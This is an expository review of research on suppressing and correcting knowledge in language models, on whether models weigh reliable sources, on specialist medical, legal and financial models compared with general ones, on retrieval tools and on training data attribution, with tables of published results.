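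In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much retraining it took to restore general biology knowledge in much smaller models, which had 254 million weights and were trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match one trained on all the data.

| How the team limited biology knowledge | Biology text needed to regain it |
|---|---|
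| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to removable weights | 92 million tokens |

The model that had unlearned biology needed about a seventh as much text to relearn it as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data needed to learn it. This suggests that unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place.

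The last row describes knowledge localisation, an alternative to filtering. The team reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, and the team trained the model on some of the other text with those weights switched off. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero.

Localisation doesn't require perfect labelling, because unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change the reserved weights. In a smaller experiment on removing Spanish, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish but retained only as much as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. In the Wikipedia experiment, localisation slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. The team has not shown that the method works in large models.

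Unrelated training may revive suppressed knowledge because that knowledge shares weights with other things the model knows. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, using two-layer networks trained to recognise logical patterns that researchers can read directly from the weights.

Two common unlearning methods stopped the networks from recognising a chosen pattern but left its encoding almost unchanged. Further training on other patterns then restored recognition in 46% of runs with one method and 83% with the other. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift would not explain. In a new network trained to imitate the old one using only the other patterns, unrelated training never restored recognition of the chosen pattern.

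Filtering fine-tuning data cannot achieve this kind of absence, because the base model has already learned from its pretraining data. A developer would have to filter the pretraining data, use a base model whose developer had done so, or train a replacement that never sees the unwanted material. Even then, the model can use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well on questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

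O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filtering by adding false documents about the subject near the end of pretraining. This didn't substantially suppress the knowledge, and some models then scored higher on the tests, perhaps because the documents helped them guess. The team suspects that the documents didn't form a coherent alternative because they were rewritten one at a time. A developer who corrects medical documents individually, without making them consistent with one another, could have the same problem.

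### How long a correction lasts

A correction can fade even if no later training contradicts it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed 50 facts in GPT-2 XL by several methods and then fine-tuned the model on other material, after removing any text that contained the main words of the changed facts. The model still lost many of the changes, while its recall of untouched facts from pretraining stayed at about 80%.

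In one case, they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After two passes of fine-tuning | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7% |

The edit did not last, even though the model was highly confident in "Apple". When the edit faded, the original answer did not return, and in most cases the model switched to another answer of the same kind. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that the edit had erased the original fact, but the original answer's low probability alone can't establish that.

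Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found that when fine-tuning removes an edit, the model's original answer sometimes returns, but not always. After fine-tuning removed an edit that placed an Indian television programme in Poland, the model answered India again. Another edit moved an artist's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and once fine-tuning had removed it, the model answered London. Edits to common words seemed to last longer than edits to rare ones.

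Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning does not reliably protect a correction. Wen and Zhang preserved single edits by fine-tuning only layers far from the edited one. But when Cheng and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama 2 and fine-tuned only the other layers, the edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72%. When they fine-tuned every layer instead, it was 98%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers causes larger changes in each.

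These studies mostly concern direct edits to a few layers. Corrections taught through thousands of varied documents may last longer, since such training can produce considerable belief depth. Finding out requires fine-tuning the corrected model on something else and testing the correction again.

### When the myth could return

Suppose a developer corrects a chatbot's belief that antibiotics cure colds, then fine-tunes it on appointment-booking conversations. If the correction fades, the myth is more likely to return than Microsoft was in the example above, because "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" has only two obvious answers, while a question about a software developer has many possible ones.

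Further medical training could also bring the myth back. If the next set of documents covers bacterial infections, most of the treatments in it will be antibiotics. Training on these documents could make the model more likely to recommend antibiotics in general, including for colds, even though every new document is correct. The problem might disappear as training continues, or the developer might stop training when it is at its worst.

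A defender of the product could reply that hidden knowledge doesn't matter if ordinary use never brings it out. Patients ask the model questions and can't retrain it.

The grammar experiment partly supports this reply. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, in which about half of the rules had been deleted, and had it generate the rest. The model interpreted the deleted rules correctly but almost always continued with kept ones. By analogy, a patient who mentions the myth won't necessarily cause the chatbot to repeat it. However, the experiment couldn't imitate a patient who argues and insists.

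The reply is weaker when a developer keeps updating the product. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues and by Kodama and colleagues, harmless training on unrelated material revived what earlier training had suppressed. A developer who relies on suppression therefore has to repeat the tests after every change to the weights, even changes that have nothing to do with medicine.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a chatbot answers 300 representative questions about colds without repeating the myth, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 such questions from patients could produce 1,000 answers that repeat the myth. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 questions without a failure.

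## Whether models learn to trust some sources over others

A model that has learned both a myth and its correction could give more weight to the better source. Many people who read that a chatbot was "trained on reputable sources" probably assume that it does this, just as they would believe a medical journal over a forum post.

The assumption that models learn to trust some sources over others covers two abilities, and a model could have either without the other. It might give some sources more weight during training, so that a statement in a journal changes its stored knowledge more than the same statement on a forum. Or it might give more weight to some of the sources in its prompt.

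### Learning more from a reliable source

The training loss has no term for who wrote a passage, but ordinary training can still teach a model which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated this with experiments first released in 2023. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages:

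1. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, and trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions of who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two tags, both random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers: if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted.
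2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions, and then asked it about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the new alias had come with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. It also appeared when the team trained small models from scratch, and it tended to grow with model size.

A possible explanation starts from what one training step does. Training on a definition moves the weights by −η · g_def, where η is the size of the step and g_def is the gradient, the direction in which the definition's loss rises fastest. This lowers the loss on a related question by about

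η · ⟨g_def, g_question⟩

so a definition helps with a question only as far as the two gradients point the same way. After the first stage, the gradients matched better for definitions with the reliable tag. The model could therefore learn to predict both kinds of definition equally well, as it did, and still use one kind more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't regard the mechanism as settled.

Other results complicate the idea that the model "trusted" the tag. When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this. In another version, the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more strongly than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones, which suggests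 that a source with a good record can pass on its mistakes.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. In their training data, the outlets gave conflicting accounts of what each of 60 fictional chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on this text and asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

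| How often the unsourced text agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75%, the model chose the more reliable outlet nearly every time, rather than following each outlet in proportion to its record. However, it only had to recall a description. Early tests of whether models would act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

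In both experiments, "reliable" meant that a source agreed with the rest of the training data. Training included no other evidence of what was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could learn to trust conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in the same way if enough other text supports them.

### Labels on pretraining documents

Labels can also help a model learn when most of its training text is useless. In a 2024 part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose details came up 100 times each. The other seven eighths was junk, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people's biographies, most of which were never used. Adding the junk cut the amount of useful information the models could store to about a twentieth of what they could store without it.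 Starting every useful biography with a special token raised this to about half.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a website's domain name and suggest adding domain names to real pretraining documents. But the junk text in their experiments described different people from the useful text, so the two never contradicted each other. The token affected which facts the models stored, but the experiments didn't test which source the models would favor when two disagreed. Marking the junk instead of the useful text also worked.

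In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way needed 160 billion tokens to reach the average score that ordinary training reached with 240 billion.

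The benefit depends on the setting. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found a similar saving from full web addresses, but only when the test prompts included worked examples. It could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' procedure, perhaps because it used different data and tests. Rough quality scores and broad topic labels didn't help, though *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) later found that more detailed ones did. The table compares average test scores with those from ordinary training.

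| Label before each document | Gao and colleagues | Fan, Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | +1.1 points | +1.0 |
| Domain name | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Random code for each domain | +1.0 | – |
| Detailed topic written by a model | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Detailed quality score | – | +0.6 |
| Quality score with three levels | – | −0.1 |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | – | +0.4 |

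These results suggest that most of the gain comes from grouping similar documents, which may make the patterns in each group easier to learn. Random codes worked as well as real domain names, and topics worked nearly as well. If the model were learning to trust good sources, even a three-level quality score should have helped, although that score measures how educational a page seems, not whether it is true.

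The random codes show that the gain doesn't depend on the model recognising a respected name, but they don't rule out trust altogether. The tags in the alias experiment were random too, and the model still learned from experience which one was reliable. Gao and colleagues leave open whether models learn to prioritise useful sources or only organise the text better. Their benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, so they couldn't show which of two contradictory sources a model would believe.

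Naming a source in the prompt can still change a model's answers. With no worked examples in the prompt, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7% on a test of common sense. Putting the address of a trivia site before each question raised the score to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. The model had apparently learned what kind of text each site contains, including how accurate it tends to be. Patients don't include such an address when they type a question into a chatbot.

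### Famous names without a track record

Slocum and colleagues tested directly whether credible sources make a claim easier to implant. They took the synthetic documents that implanted their false claims and had a language model make four new versions:

- one citing well-known, credible people and institutions
- one citing believable but invented ones
- one with no names or signs of credibility
- one with everyday words in place of technical language.

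Changing or removing the names made no clear difference. Rewriting the documents in everyday language somewhat reduced acceptance of the claims on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Making the documents consistent and direct mattered more than any of these changes.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on tags and news outlets, but in those experiments the source of a statement predicted whether other text supported it. In the documents Slocum and colleagues used, every source supported the same claim, so paying attention to the source names would not have improved the model's predictions. The effect of the tags was also small, and thousands of documents repeating one claim could easily have hidden an effect of that size.

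The alias experiment shows that a model can carry a source's reputation from one stage of training to the next. Llama 3.3 70B had already been trained on a lot of text about real institutions before Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned it. If pretraining had taught it to learn much more from respected institutions, their names should have made some difference. But citing an institution in a document isn't the same as the institution publishing it, and pretraining might have taught the model to respond more to a web address than to a name in the text.

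### Sources in the prompt

Models do respond to sources in their prompts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models had no stored knowledge to fall back on. The team measured each model's probability of choosing table A's answer, with and without named sources:

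source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

They also swapped the order of the tables, because models often favour an option because of its position. Overall, government agencies ranked first, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

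Repetition overturned this ranking. When the prompt showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's conflicting table once, every model favoured the user's answer, although the second copy added no evidence. The repetition shifted preferences by about 30 percentage points on average. Naming two users above a single copy of the table shifted them by only about 6 points, so the models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

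Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained a small Gemma model to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by about 79% and mostly preserved the model's preferences among sources, even for kinds of source not in the fine-tuning data. It made the model apply its existing preferences more consistently, but didn't teach it which sources it should prefer.

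Schuster and colleagues used equally plausible answers and didn't let the models reason before choosing. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models tasks closer to web research. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. In one example, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls $9.5 billion.

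When a good source and a bad one disagreed, models often chose the good one, and models that reasoned before answering did best. They did much worse when the only relevant document was a story or an unattributed rant. The models were told to ignore untrustworthy sources and say when they didn't know, but every model repeated the unreliable answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. Yet when asked, all of them could identify the better sources. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

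The models also did worse on pairs of real news articles, which were closer in style than an encyclopedia and a story. This suggests that the models relied partly on a document's style.

Knowing how reliable a source is and using that knowledge are different skills. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that uses real news outlets with independent reliability ratings to separate errors in the first skill from errors in the second.

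Other tests state the source's reliability outright, which leaves the model only the job of using it. Suppose a source answers questions with four options and is right with probability r, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other three. By Bayes' rule, its advice should multiply the odds of the option it recommends by

3r / (1 − r)

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that a Gemma and a Qwen model moved substantially towards the option a source recommended, even when the source was right only 25% or 0% of the time. With four options, 25% is no better than guessing, so the advice should change nothing, and at 0% it should rule the option out. Advice from a source that is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds of the recommended option by 27.

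Models also differ widely in how much a source's stated accuracy affects whether they follow it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a source's wrong answer. When the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%, the rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. GPT-5.4's rate hardly changed. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, because following a source described as 90% accurate can be reasonable even when its answer is wrong. But a company that switches models may also change how much its product defers to the sources it retrieves.

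### What the training data would have to contain

A model has no reason to defer to a source merely because people respect it. For training to teach a model to believe medical journals over forums, the data would need several features:

- Labels: each document shows where it came from, preferably before its text. Developers usually discard this information before pretraining, according to Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi.
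- Disagreement: journals and forums give different answers to the same questions.
- A way to tell who was right: other text, such as exam answers or case reports, agrees with the journals more often than with the forums.
- Range: this happens across enough subjects for the model to apply the lesson to a new one.

A curated corpus usually lacks disagreement between sources because it contains only reputable ones. Fine-tuning on such a corpus can teach a model what journals contain, but not that journals are more reliable than forums, because the corpus has no forum posts for comparison. The model would have to learn that difference in reliability from its pretraining data.

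A model could also learn from pretraining to trust the less reliable source. Suppose a guideline advises against antibiotics for colds, but most other text on the subject comes from forum posts by people who credit antibiotics with their recovery. Colds clear up anyway, so there will be many such posts. On this subject, the forum predicts the rest of the text better than the guideline does. Guidelines may still be the better predictor across medicine as a whole, but the model would learn this only from text consistent with them.

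Even a source with a good record can be more reliable on some topics than on others. A cardiology journal deserves more trust on heart failure than on sunburn, but a model that learned only to believe journals in general would trust it equally on both. To learn the difference, the model would need training data that shows which topics each source is reliable on, as well as how often it is reliable.

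A developer could build a dataset with these features by labelling documents of mixed quality and adding questions whose answers follow the better ones. Some of the documents would contain false claims, which the model might absorb despite the labels. To test whether the model applies what it learned to new conflicts, the developer could then train two copies of it on invented disagreements between a journal and a forum, swapping which source makes which claim in the second copy, and ask both copies about the subject without naming either source. If both copies' answers follow the journal, the model has learned to give it more weight.

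## How models trained on specialist sources compare with general models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on medical text such as journals makes a language model better at answering medical questions. They compared seven medical models with the models their developers had started from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did significantly worse in 38.2%.

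Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, extended the study to ten models and added questions about patients' clinical notes. The models all derive from Llama 2, Llama 3 or an early Mistral, so their scores are out of date, but few later studies have compared models as carefully.

### A fair comparison

Comparing a medical model with its own base model shows the effect of the medical text, because the two otherwise match. A comparison with an unrelated general model also reflects any differences in size, design and pretraining.

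The prompt can still favour one model over the other, because small changes in layout affect accuracy. On one test, a medical model did best when the prompt marked the question with asterisks and an equals sign, while its base model did best with hash marks and a colon. The team therefore tried up to 110 combinations of layout and worked examples separately for each model, and kept the one that scored best on a set of practice questions.

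They then calculated the difference in accuracy on the test questions and recalculated it for 10,000 random redraws of those questions. A medical model counted as better only if the middle 95% of these differences were above zero. The medical knowledge results leave out three of the ten models, whose developers had already trained them on the exam datasets.

| Questions | Test conditions | Medical model wins | Ties | Loses |
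|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No worked examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| | Three worked examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| | Both models fine-tuned on similar questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No worked examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| | Three worked examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| | Both models fine-tuned on similar questions | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

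The two MediTron models come closest to what advertisements for health chatbots describe. Their developers continued pretraining Llama 2 on PubMed articles and on guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization. When the models wrote their answers freely, as in the table, neither MediTron model won any medical knowledge comparisons until the team fine-tuned both the medical and general models on exam questions. Each MediTron model then won 75%. When the team restricted answers to the option letters, the larger MediTron won 30.8% of the comparisons without fine-tuning or worked examples, so it had evidently learned something useful from the medical sources. Across all the medical models, though, the average gain after fine-tuning on exam questions was only 1.6 percentage points.

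A tie between a medical model and its base model is hard to interpret. PubMed articles are public, so the base model may have already learned from the same ones in pretraining. If so, a tie would mean that the medical training repeated what the model already knew, not that the model failed to learn from it.

### Gains that need no new knowledge

The same study shows how easily a developer could report a large improvement through evaluation choices alone, without changing the models. When the researchers chose prompts to suit only the medical models and counted any lead in accuracy as a win, however small, the win rate on medical knowledge questions asked without worked examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. For one of these models, Clinical-Camel-70B, choosing the prompt in its favour was enough to change the results from no wins and 36.4% losses to 54.5% wins and no losses.

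Answer format can have a similar effect. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost every clinical-note comparison in which the prompts had no worked examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the team restricted both models to the letters of the answer options, BioMedGPT-LM-7B won half of these comparisons. Conversely, if a base model has had no practice at answering questions, a medical version trained partly on conversations may gain many points by learning to reply in the expected form, which would fit the results of the LIMA experiment.

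Models also score higher when their training data includes the test questions. The three models that Jeong and colleagues left out would have had an advantage on the medical exams even if they had learned little else about medicine. General models may have the same advantage, since web text contains many public tests.

Either kind of model can look better than it is when compared with a weak baseline. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Medical AI* (2026) fine-tuned general models on medical questions and answers, and found that they did far better than BioGPT, an older model pretrained on biomedical literature. But BioGPT was not fine-tuned for the task, so the result doesn't separate the effect of its pretraining sources from the effect of fine-tuning.

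Old base models often hold specialist models back. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two older Chinese legal models averaged 0.37 and 0.45 on a test of legal reasoning, compared with 0.75 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A newly trained legal model had the highest score for legal knowledge, at 0.689 compared with Gemini's 0.644.

### Medical models since 2025

Later paired comparisons in medicine still give mixed results. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a general version of Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. UltraMedical chose the right definition of a medical term 74.1% of the time and the general model 76.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked whether a term in a patient's notes was jargon, a task where guessing would score 50%, UltraMedical was right 53.1% of the time and the general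 model 58.8%.

Nearly all of UltraMedical's additional errors came from labelling ordinary words as jargon. Keng and Sun also measured how much each part of the two models contributed to the answers. The same four parts were best at choosing definitions in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to parts that favoured the answer "jargon". Fine-tuning seems to have changed how much weight existing knowledge gets more than how that knowledge is organised.

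*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could critically appraise research when given the full scientific articles. It compared specialist models with general ones in pairs, and only one pair differed significantly in performance.

The clearest medical gains come from training on German text. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three general models on 5.1 billion words of German medical text.

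| Model | Before | After medical training | After merging with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The figures are averages over four German medical tests. Merging blends the new weights with the old ones to restore the model's ability to follow instructions. The two smaller models improved by about 6 points, but the 24B model gained only 1.6 points from the medical text, which is within the margin of error. Even before medical training, it scored well above both specialised 7B models.

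Doll and colleagues built the German corpus by using a classifier to pick out the medical pages in a general web crawl, which includes forum posts and blogs. The classifier selected pages by subject and not by reliability, so this corpus was not a collection of reputable sources either. Models can therefore improve on medical exams by training on more medical web pages, including the kind that readers would assume a developer had excluded from a model labelled "trained on reputable sources".

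### Law and finance

The strongest recent case for specialist training comes from Chinese law. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the base versions of Qwen3 three more stages of training. They first continued pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal. They then used supervised fine-tuning on worked legal reasoning, and finally reinforcement learning, with rewards for tasks such as reciting statutes and answering multiple-choice questions with 16 options.

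They also tested models trained without some stages. The table shows the scores of the 8-billion-weight models on LexEval, a broad set of legal tasks, and JEC-QA, which uses questions from China's national legal qualification exam.

| Model | LexEval | JEC-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general version | 60.1 | 44.6 |
| Base model with legal supervised fine-tuning | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| The same, with continued pretraining first | 68.3 | 56.4 |
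| All three stages | 71.2 | 62.4 |

LegalOne beat the general version by 11 points on LexEval and almost 18 on JEC-QA, but only the step from the second row to the third isolates the effect of continued pretraining, which added 4.6 points on LexEval and 3.8 on JEC-QA. Reinforcement learning added more than that on JEC-QA, and part of that training was practice with multiple-choice questions. Continued pretraining also used paraphrases and explanations that a larger Qwen model had written from legal sources, so its gains aren't due to the original documents alone.

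Kimi K2 Thinking, a general model with about a trillion weights, still did slightly better, scoring 72.8 on LexEval and 65.3 on JEC-QA. LegalOne's advantage over models of its own size also didn't extend to every legal task. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tested how well models judge legal answers and found no clear advantage for LegalOne-8B.

Specialist text also helps smaller models that sort or search documents. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) reports that, after training on 2 trillion tokens of general text, further training on 13 billion tokens of US court opinions significantly improved performance on tasks about such opinions.

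The best-known specialist model in finance is Bloomberg's, described in *BloombergGPT* (2023). It outperformed the general open models of its time on financial tasks, but GPT-4 soon overtook it on several of the same tests. More recently, Xue and colleagues showed that supplying missing background knowledge before supervised fine-tuning can raise scores on financial tests.

Developers often have good reason to include general text when training a specialist model. For the Korean legal model *LegalMidm* (2026), mixing general text into both continued pretraining and instruction tuning gave better legal results than using legal text alone. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on German law lowered its score on a broad knowledge test only slightly, from 71.6 to 71.0. Its knowledge of other subjects therefore still came from its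 original pretraining.

### Training from scratch on selected text

A developer who wants a model that learned nothing from the general web has to control pretraining itself. The main obstacle is getting enough text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Two models with 7 billion weights each, trained on it for 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with similar amounts of compute.

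So restricting the sources reduced ability only slightly when the number of training tokens was fixed. The restriction reduces ability mainly by limiting how many tokens are available. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as the larger of these two runs. Other languages have far less open text. *The German Commons* (2025) contains 154 billion tokens, about 3% of what the smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on.

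An open licence permits people to copy a text but doesn't show that the text is true. Selecting only medically reliable texts would exclude most of what these collections contain, leaving an even smaller corpus.

Developers of specialist models therefore tend to mix specialist and general text. Bloomberg trained its model from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models pretrained on 80 billion tokens of hospital records and 627 billion from the internet. After fine-tuning on hospital tasks such as predicting readmissions, the version with a billion weights beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. This is strong evidence for specialist pretraining where the records are private and no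 general model could have learned from them, although almost 90% of Lang1's pretraining text came from the internet.

### Retrieval from approved sources

Retrieval avoids the problem of scale because the approved collection only has to contain the answers. The experiments by O'Neill and colleagues with invented facts and by Raghavendra and colleagues with recent news showed that a model can often use a fact better when the prompt contains it than when it has to recall it from training.

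In those experiments, the model received the correct text, but a real product has to find it and then report it accurately. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve from the companies' own databases. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting both false statements and citations that didn't support the claim. They hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, and the products have changed since.

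In medicine, two recent studies of OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that leading general models did better than OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI. Reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training (*Peer Review File*, 2026), so the team added 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a GPT-based assistant at the NYU Langone hospitals. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them.

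The newer general models in this round averaged 3.52 to 3.62, compared with 3.24 for OpenEvidence and 3.17 for UpToDate. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content or hallucinations, so the ratings don't show that the general models were safer.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four measures, with its largest lead on the quality of sources.

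Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence helped collect the data for the study by Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians, though none of the authors works for the company. OpenEvidence accused the NYU team behind the other study of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The team stands by its results and its disclosures.

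The source of the questions may matter as much. The NYU questions came from people using a general model, and the other study's came from people using OpenEvidence. In each study, the type of system those users had chosen won. When Feng and colleagues used questions from a public benchmark instead, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. Answer length also influenced the ratings, since every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two.

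### When the model answers from memory

A model may answer from its stored knowledge even when the right document is in its prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) measured this in *Memory vs. Context?*, using 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital of Poland.

Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 7% for company headquarters locations and founders to 58% for countries' official languages. Some of the rates were low because the smaller models had never learned the facts, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of following the prompt. Larger models relied on memory more often.

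In this experiment the memorised answer was correct. The same kind of conflict arises when a new guideline contradicts an old one, but then a model that relies on memory gives outdated advice. When the team replaced the single sentence with about 120 tokens of coherent text supporting the same claim, every model became more likely to follow the prompt.

The outcome also depended on the wording of the question and the model's post-training. Rephrasing the question alone changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model. Post-training raised reliance on memory by an average of 21 points in one version of Mistral's Ministral 3 and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. A company that tests its product with one model and one style of question can't assume that the result will hold if it changes either.

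### What a buyer can infer from a score

A benchmark score measures how often a model is right, but it doesn't show where the model learned its answers. In the German study, the specialised 24-billion-weight model scored 74.9% after merging, and the general model it came from scored 71.9%. Both models must therefore have been right on at least 46.8% of questions (74.9 + 71.9 − 100). This means the general model also correctly answered well over half of the questions the specialist got right, and the true share is probably much higher. The specialist's score gives no reason to credit those answers to the medical corpus.

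The gap between the two scores is more informative, but it is a net figure. In Keng and Sun's jargon test, the models' scores differed by less than 6 points, yet one model was right and the other wrong on 565 of 2,990 questions, or 19%. Fine-tuning can correct many answers and make many others wrong while barely changing the total score.

Most exam questions also have settled answers on which journals and good websites agree, so a model could get them right from either. A buyer can learn which source a fine-tuned model follows by asking how it does on questions where the curated corpus contradicts the base model's answer. For a retrieval product, the buyer can change a fact in the retrieved passage and see whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the tool probably didn't get the answer from the document it cites.

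## Tracing an answer back to its training data

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused an output. For a model trained on reputable sources, it could in principle show whether a piece of advice came from a guideline or a forum.

### Three questions about a document

Someone who asks where an answer came from may want to know whether a training document states the answer, whether it contains the same wording, or whether the answer would change without it. These questions can pick out different documents. Suppose a chatbot says, "Antibiotics do not work on viruses, so they won't cure your cold," and its training data included these texts:

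| Training text | States the answer? | Same wording? | Would the answer change without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guideline: "Antibacterial drugs bring no benefit in the common cold" | Yes | No | No, because many other texts agree |
| A forum post: "They say antibiotics do not work on viruses, but they cured my cold" | No | Yes | No |
| A lecture on how penicillin attacks cell walls, which viruses lack | No | No | Yes |

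The last column is invented, but experiments have found real passages that affect an answer without stating it.

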